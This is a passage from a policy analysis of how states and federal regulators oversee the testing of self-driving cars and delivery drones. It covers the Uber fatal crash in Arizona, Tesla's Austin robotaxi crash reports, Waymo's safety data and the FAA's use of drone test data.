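| 1.5 | It reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
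| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel, with the car at 39 miles per hour |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

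Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to reduce its severity.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The standard braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the true figures might be somewhat worse. However, a British research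 centre's track tests also found that the standard car could stop or slow sharply.

That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television programme on a phone. She had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond.

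Uber had made such inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. The self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

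The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It also criticised the state for having no safety-focused application process and for failing to create one after the crash.

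### How the facts became public

Nearly everything outsiders knew about Uber's Arizona tests before the crash came from leaks. In March 2017 the news site Recode obtained internal documents showing that operators had to take over once every 0.8 miles, down from 0.9 miles in late January. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reported a similar rate, about once per mile, for Arizona alone. The New York Times published Uber's target of 13 miles per intervention only after the woman's death. Morris (2018) wrote in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber had sometimes misled people about its programme and its failures, and that Arizona's regulators had done little about the warning signs.

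The more useful facts came out later, in the report that the NTSB adopted in November 2019. It disclosed the braking delay, the discarded tracking history and the number of operators whom Uber had caught using phones. It also gave the first full count of earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, which totaled 37 across all its test locations between September 2016 and March 2018. California would have published any that happened on its roads, but it could not require Uber to report those that happened elsewhere.

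Uber had some of the missing evidence, such as the intervention rates, but did not share it. Uber also did not fully know what its own records contained. It could watch its operators on video but seldom did. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, yet the software could not anticipate such a pedestrian even after Uber's cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times. A clean record on that route reflected the operators' alertness as well as the software's ability, and Uber had just cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

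### Would California's rules have prevented the death?

California's reporting rules would probably not have revealed the fault. If Uber had accepted a permit in December 2016, its first disengagement report would have been due on January 1, 2018, eleven weeks before the crash. That report would presumably have shown a very high rate of interventions. It would not have disclosed that the car delayed its braking or that supervisors weren't watching the operators. The crash reports would not have looked alarming either. In 33 of the 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle hit Uber's car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. Uber's car struck a bent post in one of the remaining incidents and a parked car in the other.

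Recode had also published a leaked version of the most damaging number a year before the crash, and neither Uber nor Arizona stopped the tests. A figure in an official report would have been harder to dismiss, and the DMV could have acted on it by restricting a permit. Still, the response to the leak gives little reason to think that publishing intervention rates would have been enough.

The same accident could have happened in San Francisco. Uber had resumed testing there by the time of the crash, and NTSB reports that all the Volvos of that model in its fleet used the same system. California reviews applications before testing begins, which might have offered more protection, but Uber evidently hadn't had to fix the software to test there. The permit conditions that NTSB describes also don't include a second operator. However, Arizona's rules made it easier for Uber to drive more cars and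 therefore to run the risk more often.

A rule aimed at the operator's attention would have had a better chance of preventing the crash. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no testing guidance before the crash. It published guidance in July 2018, and state officials told NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it. Under the guidance, a company testing above 25 miles per hour must either put a second operator in the car or give a lone operator extra training. Applying for a permit is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the state required more information from each before approving its application. NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that experts review the application. It also acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether any state's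 rules make testing safer.

The strongest case against Arizona is therefore about how it permitted testing, more than about what it required companies to disclose. Uber fixed the faults once it had a reason to look for them. By December 2018 it had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, ended the braking delay and restored the second operator. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version of its software from that September began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. A reviewer who asked in 2017 what would happen if the operator looked away might have prompted some of those changes earlier, but only by insisting on a good answer.

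### Waymo's service and Arizona's rules today

Arizona's defenders can point to Waymo, which chose Chandler for what Insurance Journal expected to be the first robotaxi business open to the American public. It opened a limited service at the end of 2018. Few other places could have given Waymo experience running cars without drivers. Arizona had allowed cars with nobody inside since 2015. California had no rules for driverless tests until April 2018, and Waymo, the only company with a permit for them, had not started any there when the NTSB finished its report. California's test permits also barred companies from charging passengers. Pennsylvania required a driver in the car. Tests with a safety driver can't fully show how a car behaves when nobody can take over, so a developer eventually has to test without one somewhere.

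This is a good argument for letting such a service begin, but it doesn't explain why Arizona required no test reports. Waymo could have driven the same miles and sent the state a record of its crashes and near misses. Instead, the public depended largely on what Waymo chose to release, at least until federal crash reporting began in 2021. Its experience in a dry, sunny suburb also didn't show how well its cars would drive in snow or a dense city centre.

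Arizona's approach has changed little since the crash. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after it, but other companies could keep testing as Uber had. In 2021 the legislature put much of the March 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Companies must follow federal and state law and the department's policies. Under the 2018 order, those that want to operate without a person in the car must also certify that the car meets the basic requirements. The department's summary of the rules does not mention the expert review that NTSB recommended.

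California can now obtain evidence from tests in other states. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 500,000 test miles for a heavy self-driving truck at each stage before commercial use. A company that wants to test trucks without a driver may count some miles from outside California towards this total if the roads, speeds, climate and other conditions were the same or comparable. It must also give California the same kinds of data that the state requires for tests on its own roads. A truck developer can still test in Arizona, but if it wants California to count those miles, it has to keep records that Arizona may not require.

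## Tesla's robotaxis in Texas and the federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, companies testing self-driving cars have had to report crashes to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even in states with no reporting rules. When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, the state required almost no evidence from it. Most of what outsiders know about the service's crashes comes from the federal reports, and Tesla kept the most informative part of those reports secret for most of a year.

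### What the federal order requires

The duty to report crashes comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the order. It covers crashes on any public road in the United States, but applies only to companies that NHTSA has named. There were 106 such companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

A company must report a crash if its system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't leave out a crash because a driver took over at the last moment. The duty begins when the company hears of a crash, even if it has not verified the claim. Companies have lighter reporting duties for Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but need an attentive human driver, than for systems at Level 3 and above.

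| Result of the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller property damage | By the 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

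Fines for late, incomplete or false reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, including the company, the vehicle model, the road type and what the car collided with. A company can ask to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Without these it is hard to tell why a crash happened. NHTSA can reject the request, but it keeps the information secret until it decides. It says it can't release confidential information even to state governments, so a Texas official who wanted a withheld narrative would have had to get it from Tesla.

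The 2025 amendment cut the estimated paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists the changes, which include the $1,000 threshold, an end to most duplicate reports, and updates only when a company has new information. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare. Most of these changes seem sensible, but the last one makes it harder to tell when a company has failed to report a crash. Filing nothing used to breach the order, but now it usually means that the company had no crashes. NHTSA looks for missing crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

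The order has never required companies to report exposure data, such as how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. When commenters asked for mileage in 2026, NHTSA refused, saying the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also declined to require reports of near misses. NHTSA can demand mileage when it investigates a company, so the omission affects the agency less than it affects everyone else.

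### Texas's rules and the choice of Austin

When Tesla launched its robotaxis in Texas, a 2017 law, Senate Bill 2205, governed driverless cars there. A company could charge for rides in a car with no driver if the car could obey traffic law, carried a data recorder, and was registered and insured. The company needed no state permit for automated driving, and cities could not add their own rules. Two days before the launch, Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 2807, which from 2026 requires companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially. Applicants certify that their vehicles meet basic conditions and supply a plan for emergency services, and the department can suspend a company whose cars endanger the public. The new law does not require regular reports of test miles or disengagements.

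Tesla could not have opened a driverless service in California that June because it lacked the permits for driverless testing and service. It had a permit to test with a safety driver, but had reported no automated test miles there since 2019. The ride service it started in the San Francisco Bay Area that summer used human drivers supervising a Level 2 system. Tesla still can't offer paid driverless rides in California, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company.

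In Austin, where Tesla presented its cars as automated, it had to report even minor collisions to NHTSA. Although California is the stricter state, Tesla's Level 2 service there generated no disengagement reports, and the company had to report only serious crashes to NHTSA. As in Uber's dispute with California, how a company labels its system can matter as much as the state where it operates.

Tesla's reasons for choosing Austin are less well documented than Uber's for choosing Arizona. Tesla has its headquarters and a large factory in Austin, so the city was a natural place to start whatever the rules were. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in October 2024 that California's approval process was long and not fully in Tesla's control. Texas's rules made a launch in June 2025 possible, though they may not have determined the choice of city.

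### The 17 crash narratives

Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The public could not tell what had caused them, because Tesla had marked the narrative description of every crash confidential. Other operators, including Waymo and Zoox, published theirs. Tesla argued that publishing the narratives would harm it financially by letting competitors judge its progress.

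In May 2026 Tesla refiled its old reports without the redactions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* gives the substance of all 17 narratives, which cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. Every crash involved a Model Y in Austin with a safety monitor aboard. The crashes are grouped by cause below.

| Cause | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | Drivers who ran into the back of it at red lights, a bus that sideswiped it |
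| The automated system hit a fixed or parked object | 5 | A metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole |
| A remote human operator hit an object | 2 | A fence, a construction barricade |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | The dog ran off afterwards |
| Uneven pavement punctured a tyre | 1 | The flat tyre then touched a curb |

By Tesla's account, then, its software was clearly at fault in five of the 17 crashes. EVwire put the average speed at 5.9 miles per hour. The only person who went to hospital was a safety monitor who reported pain after an SUV rear-ended the car as it crept forward at a yield sign. Electrek had criticised the redactions but acknowledged that the narratives mostly helped Tesla. It also asked whether overcautious driving makes such rear-end collisions more likely, but the narratives are not enough to answer that.

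They are also Tesla's own descriptions, and its reports aren't always consistent. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes a later crash in which, according to Tesla's narrative, an SUV reversed into its stopped car. Another field in Tesla's report lists the Tesla as backing up.

For most of a year, Tesla had hidden a better record than many critics supposed. The unravelling argument implies that it would have published the narratives, because everyone knew they existed. Its stated fear of competitors may explain the secrecy. The two crashes under remote control may also have contributed, since withholding only those two narratives would have drawn attention to them.

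### Crashes under remote control

Both of those crashes began when a safety monitor asked for help. In July 2025 a remote operator took over, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Tesla had told lawmakers that it lets remote operators drive its cars only below 10 miles per hour, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). That limit probably kept the damage small.

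Before May 2026, readers of the public reports could not have known about the remote drivers, because Tesla had never entered a remote operator in the field for who was driving. It first did so after a Houston crash that month in which an operator trying to free a car from a dead-end road hit a tree stump. By September there had been five crashes with a remote operator driving, according to Motorhead, and in each case Tesla told NHTSA that its automated system was engaged. A reader who saw only the field for whether the system was engaged would blame the software for a human's driving, although in at least four of the five crashes the software had first stopped or been unable to continue.

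Waymo, by contrast, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the car's software but do not drive. Some can move a stuck car forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said it had never used that function outside training.

Tesla's crash reports cover only crashes, so every remote intervention in them necessarily ended in a collision. Electrek points out this pattern and acknowledges that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over. The five crashes could therefore have come from a few dozen interventions or from many thousands.

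### Why outsiders' crash rates are fragile

In early 2026, critics estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, by dividing roughly 800,000 miles by 14 crashes. Tesla had not published the 800,000 figure, which was an extrapolation from about 700,000 paid miles through November. Paid miles leave out trips without passengers, yet at least three of 17 crashes happened with no passenger in the car.

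Even if the mileage were known exactly, 14 crashes would be too few for a precise rate. If crashes occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. For the five collisions attributable to the software, the highest plausible rate is about seven times the lowest. Estimates for single cities are even less reliable. Electrek cites a tracking website that found only three active Tesla robotaxis in Houston, so the tree-stump crash is almost no evidence of how safe the service is there.

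The safety monitors complicate the estimate further because they could intervene, so the early record reflects the car and the person together, as the record of Uber's test cars did. Comparisons with human drivers can also make Tesla's cars look worse than they are, because Tesla had to report contacts at walking pace, while human drivers often don't call the police about a scraped mirror. A fair comparison would count the same kinds of crash for both.

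Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts about three driverless crashes a month in the federal data from May to July, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

Motorhead then counts nine driverless crashes in August and six in September, and concludes that crashes were rising faster than miles, but the mileage totals suggest the opposite. Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which implies about 1.6 million after the July announcement. On those figures, the cars crashed about once per 42,000 miles through July and once per 107,000 miles afterwards. The dates don't match exactly and the numbers are small, so this is weak evidence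 that safety improved, but it is reason to doubt the decline in safety that Motorhead reports.

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October 2026. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-generated Chinese news brief, reports 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) driven with no injuries. Human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance, according to the brief. At that rate, they would have had about one injury crash over 380,000 miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Tesla's July claim therefore could not have shown that its cars were safer than human drivers, even if "notable" had included every injury.

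The October total is large enough to be informative, but the claim of no injuries conflicts with the federal data. In September, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla reported this to NHTSA as a minor injury with hospitalisation, but may have counted only confirmed injuries in its own report. One or two injuries would still be far fewer than nine, so it matters more which miles Tesla included. The total covers driving in California, where Tesla can't offer paid driverless rides.

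Tesla's safety claims about its customers' cars have similar problems. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation of those claims. Tesla had compared crashes in which its own airbags deployed with a broader federal category that covers crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. It also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older, and counted a crash only if its system had been active within five seconds of impact, not 30. The first two choices make Tesla's system look safer than a like-for-like comparison would, and the third can leave out crashes the system helped cause. The senators also complained that Tesla redacted its crash reports, but that complaint was at least partly out of date because Tesla had released the robotaxi narratives a month earlier.

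### What Waymo's published miles allow

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, although the federal order doesn't require it to, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates without guessing the distance. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin during one week of October 2026, but that Waymo drives about seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally each week.

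Waymo's researchers have also published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city the cars had driven. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries.

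This study is much better evidence than Tesla has released, but the researchers work for Waymo, and they had to estimate the human crash rates from police data that miss some crashes. The cities are mostly warm and dry, so the results may not apply in snow. The study also covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so Waymo would have expected fewer than one over this distance even if its cars were no safer than human drivers. Crash comparisons also leave out other harms. The senators cite an April 2026 news report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting.

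### Recent crashes and the next federal rule

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026. NHTSA said the next day that it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. NHTSA will review the data Tesla used to certify the Cybercab (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*).

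Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The others involved supervised versions with steering wheels, in Texas, Utah, Pennsylvania and Florida. Most were at low speed, but one was a 53-mile-per-hour collision for which Tesla listed the injuries as unknown. The public could find all eight in one federal database, regardless of what each state required.

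Crash data can also lead to repairs. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, another company testing in Texas, after identifying 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that the agency was concerned about cars that changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. NHTSA found the problem without a public crash rate, which supports its view of the order as an early warning.

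The current order lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Markey and Blumenthal want it to require mileage, fleet size and reports of incidents other than crashes, such as blocking an ambulance. NHTSA also wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. If the federal rules displaced California's new monthly mileage reports without requiring the same data, the public would know less than it does now about how much self-driving cars are driven.

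## Delivery drones tested abroad and at American test sites

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls flight over the whole United States, so a drone company could not avoid its rules by changing states, as a driverless car company could avoid California's by moving to Arizona. In the 2010s, several companies that wanted to deliver goods by drone therefore tested abroad. Others used American test sites that Congress had created partly to give the FAA evidence for new rules, but the agency made little use of the results.

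### Why American drones had to stay in sight

In 2014 a company needed individual approval from the FAA to fly a drone commercially in the United States. DOT OIG's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, counted about 300 active authorisations for public bodies such as police forces, but only 20 certificates for private operators. The FAA soon began to exempt more companies from its rules, but those companies still had to keep their drones in view, according to DOT OIG (2016).

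The restriction addressed a serious safety problem. Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window, but a drone has no pilot aboard. In 2014 no mature technology could detect other aircraft and steer around them. Radio links also failed. In August 2010 a software fault caused the Navy to temporarily lose contact with a drone helicopter, which flew into the restricted airspace around Washington.

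From August 2016 a new rule, Part 107, let certified operators fly drones under 55 pounds without prior approval, but only by day, below 400 feet, away from people and within the operator's sight. The FAA could waive most of these limits, but not the sight rule for a business carrying other people's goods for pay. For a delivery company this was close to a ban, because it limited deliveries to distances an operator could cover almost as easily on foot. Such a business also needed an air carrier certificate, as a small charter airline does.

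### Amazon in Canada and Britain

Amazon asked the FAA in July 2014 for permission to test outdoors. The FAA approved one drone model in March 2015. Days later Paul Misener, Amazon's head of global public policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the model was already obsolete. He said no other country had made Amazon wait more than a month or two, and that regulators elsewhere approved a whole category of drone, so the company could change a design without asking again. The Guardian then reported that Amazon was testing in British Columbia, about 2,000 feet from the American border. Canada had taken three weeks to approve the company's entire fleet for flights within a set block of airspace.

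This was jurisdiction shopping, and Amazon was fairly open about it. But Amazon complained about the speed and form of permission, not about having to report results. The FAA gave it a broader approval in April 2015, within weeks of the hearing, though Amazon's operators still had to watch the drone.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority offered Amazon more in July 2016, when it let the company test flying drones beyond the operator's sight in rural and suburban areas, using sensors to avoid obstacles, and having one person control several drones. The authority took part in the work and said the results would inform its future rules. Outsiders learned much less, because Amazon released a video of its first British customer delivery, which it completed in 13 minutes that December, but apparently no count of flights or failures. The trial began with only two customers near Cambridge, so even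 a perfect record would have been little evidence of safety.

### Wing and the noise complaints in Canberra

Google's drone project, later a separate company called Wing, tested deliveries to farms in Queensland in 2014. It said it had chosen Australia for the country's "progressive" drone rules. Wing also tested at home, and *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, lists it among the users of the American test sites.

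In 2018 Wing began delivering food and medicines in Bonython, a suburb of Canberra. Residents complained about the noise, and some formed a group to oppose the flights. The territory's Legislative Assembly held an inquiry, which took evidence from residents, the company and regulators, and reported in July 2019. The assembly could not set flight rules because aviation is a federal matter in Australia. The federal safety regulator assessed the safety of the flights but not their noise. When it approved a permanent service in north Canberra in April 2019, it limited the hours of flight and kept the drones away from crowds and main roads. The federal transport department later decided that aircraft-noise rules also applied to the drones, and Wing developed a quieter model.

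A remote test range would probably not have revealed the noise problem, because few people live near one. Australia's permission to fly over suburban homes therefore produced useful evidence. But most of that evidence became public because residents objected and a legislature asked questions. A company testing somewhere with less organised residents might have learned about the noise without the wider public finding out.

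### Zipline's blood deliveries in Rwanda

Zipline, a California company, began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016 under a contract with the government, which was also its regulator. The company said it went there because of medical need. Rwanda is hilly, its roads are slow in the rainy season, and blood keeps for only a short time. Zipline had to coordinate its flights with air traffic control, but Rwanda let it fly far beyond its operators' sight years before the FAA did. The rules clearly mattered, though an American suburb would hardly have had the same medical need.

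In a peer-reviewed study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) examined 12,733 orders of blood products that drones delivered to 20 health facilities in Rwanda between March 2017 and December 2019. Deliveries took 49.6 minutes on average, which was 79 or 98 minutes faster than by road, depending on how the researchers estimated road times. They also compared the trend in expired blood before and after the drones arrived, and found about seven fewer expired units per month, a 67 percent reduction after a year. Hospitals that can get blood quickly don't need to keep as much in stock, so less of it expires.

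This is good evidence that the service was useful. The researchers did not assign hospitals to drones at random, so other improvements in how hospitals managed blood could explain part of the fall in waste. But a gap of more than an hour in delivery time is hard to explain without the drones.

The study did not measure the risk to people on the ground, and it did not count crashes, emergency parachute landings or near misses with other aircraft. Even if the researchers had looked for injuries on the ground and found none, 12,733 deliveries would have ruled out only rates above about one in 4,200 deliveries. Rwanda also has far fewer private light aircraft than the United States, so an absence of collisions there would be weak evidence about the collision risk that most worried the FAA.

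### What the FAA accepted and what it asked for again

Foreign flights counted in the United States only as part of an application. In April 2019, when Wing became the first drone company to receive an air carrier certificate, it said it had given the FAA data from more than 70,000 test flights and over 3,000 deliveries to Australian homes. The FAA seems to have judged foreign drone flights case by case, whereas drug regulators have written rules for accepting foreign trial data.

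The FAA also asked for new tests. To certify a drone's design, it required the company to fly the drone through an agreed programme without any failure that caused a loss of control or an unplanned landing outside a recovery area. Matternet, which had carried laboratory samples over Swiss cities since 2017, received the first standard certificate of this kind in September 2022, after about four years of evaluation. Amazon had tested flights beyond the operator's sight in Britain from 2016, but FAA inspectors watched its drone avoid real aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon before the agency allowed such flights without ground observers in May 2024.

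Some of this repetition must have been wasteful, but much of it was reasonable because the drones had changed. In December 2024, two of Amazon's newer MK30 drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to documents from the federal crash investigation, a software update had made the drones more prone to false altitude readings in rain, so they shut off their motors as if they had landed. The new model also lacked a physical landing switch that its predecessor had used as a backup, so the older drone's safe flights in England could not have revealed the fault.

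### 15,000 flights at the American test sites

Congress ordered the FAA in 2012 to set up test sites where companies could try more complex flights. The FAA chose six in December 2013, the first opened the following April, and a seventh joined in 2016. Companies paid to use the sites. The FAA did not fund their general operations and said it therefore couldn't direct their research.

In June 2014, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no goals for what the test sites should accomplish, and recommended that it decide what data it needed from each one. The FAA agreed but gave December 31, 2017 as the date for results. The auditors replied that the FAA should decide before the flights took place.

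By GAO's count, the sites logged 14,917 test flights in an FAA database from April 2015 to the end of 2018. The records covered the length of each flight, whether the drone went beyond the operator's sight, and any accidents. But by the time of the audit, the FAA had directly used data from the sites in only a few cases. One was a noise standard, which relied on a separate research project rather than the database. FAA officials also said they planned to use the data to help decide on one company's application to deliver packages.

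The agency had no plan for analysing the rest. GAO suggested analysing accidents and lost radio links alongside the drone model, time of day and other details of each flight to see what made failures more likely, and FAA officials agreed that this could help them measure risk. Three test sites also told GAO that they were collecting potentially useful data that the FAA did not ask for.

The number of logged flights peaked at 6,008 in 2016 and fell to 2,788 in 2018. FAA officials attributed part of the fall to Part 107, which let companies run simple tests without special authorisation. The sites did not have to log those flights, although the FAA asked them to. Lighter rules within the United States therefore moved some testing out of the database without companies going abroad. Some sites and users said the remaining tests were often more complex, so the loss of useful evidence was probably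 smaller than the drop in logged flights.

Little of what the FAA did collect reached the public. The agency compiled an annual "Fact Book" that linked the sites' research to its own plans, but only its staff could read it, and officials did not plan to publish their final report to Congress either. They worried about revealing companies' proprietary information and appearing to advertise particular sites. Those concerns are fair reasons not to name a customer or describe its prototype, but they don't justify withholding a general account of the research's purpose. All seven sites and 13 of the 18 users GAO interviewed said that public information about the research was limited.

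The sites were still useful to companies. One insurance company worked with the Virginia site for more than a year, running dozens of experiments on dangers such as a drone suddenly losing power over a house. In November 2018 the FAA let the company inspect insurance claims with drones that flew over people and beyond the operator's sight, in sparsely populated areas nationwide. The FAA also gave other operators more flexible permissions after seeing that the test sites stayed safe under looser limits. The evidence worked well in support of particular requests but badly as a shared body of knowledge for writing general rules.

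The FAA already had the data, so requiring disclosure to the regulator would not have fixed this. Someone also needed to decide in advance what question the data should answer, and then pay people to analyse it.

### Flights beyond sight with someone still watching

The FAA acted on both of GAO's recommendations in 2020. It issued a plan for analysing the test-site data that September and improved its public website. GAO closed the recommendations as implemented. In its account of a later pilot programme, FAA (2021) described waivers and exemptions as a source of data that would inform rulemaking over time.

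Four years later, the inspector general found a similar weakness in BEYOND, the programme that followed the pilot. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, a trade-press account of the June 2025 audit, reports that the FAA collected data from participants but did not use comprehensive data to inform its rules. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight".) The first phase of BEYOND recorded 70,563 flights, of which 48,383 went beyond the operator's sight.

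Those flights were less like commercial deliveries than their label suggests, because on nearly all of them a second person on the ground, called a visual observer, watched the sky for other aircraft. Operators flew fewer than 763 flights, or about 2 percent, without an observer, according to *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025). In two other FAA programmes, all 85,753 flights had one. The safety record therefore reflects the combined performance of the drone and the observer, as it did for Uber's test cars and their safety drivers. Even 763 flights without an observer, all ending safely, would have ruled out only accident rates above about one in 250.

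Even the figure of 763 may be wrong. FAA records listed one operator as having used visual observers on its flights beyond visual line of sight, but the operator told the auditors it had not. The auditors also found flights that the FAA had filed under the wrong programme. Staff entered much of the data by hand, so these may be ordinary mistakes, but the use of observers affects how well the flights predict a commercial service more than any other fact.

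The flights were also unrepresentative because two of the programme's participants accounted for 95 percent of those beyond visual line of sight. The FAA had meanwhile stopped collecting data on community engagement and on economic and social benefits because its rule-writers no longer wanted them, which looks like a mistake given what happened in Canberra.

The inspector general recommended putting all the data on flights beyond the pilot's sight into one searchable store, checking it better, and telling participants how the FAA used it. The FAA agreed to all seven audit recommendations and planned to carry them out by May 31, 2026. The National Academy of Public Administration's *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025) also recommended that the agency let its research programmes share data and systematically use the technical information in waiver applications. It recommended closer cooperation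 with foreign aviation authorities that have similar research priorities, which might eventually make foreign results easier to reuse.

### The rule for routine flights, still unfinished

Permission has become much easier to get. The FAA approved 1,229 drone operations beyond the operator's line of sight in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023, and the average wait for a drone delivery company's air carrier certificate fell from two and a half years to six to eight months. But GAO noted in February 2026 that operators still need a waiver or exemption and must show how they will avoid other aircraft.

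A proposed rule called Part 108 would replace most of this case-by-case approval with a standard framework. The FAA published it on August 7, 2025, nearly a year after Congress's deadline. The final version is due by December 7, 2026. As of December 3, it had been under White House review since July 10, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

The most disputed part of the FAA's proposal would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone. This would reverse a basic assumption about right of way. Exceptions would cover aircraft using airports and heliports, busy controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026. In February, GAO found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and other aircraft would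 communicate and avoid each other.

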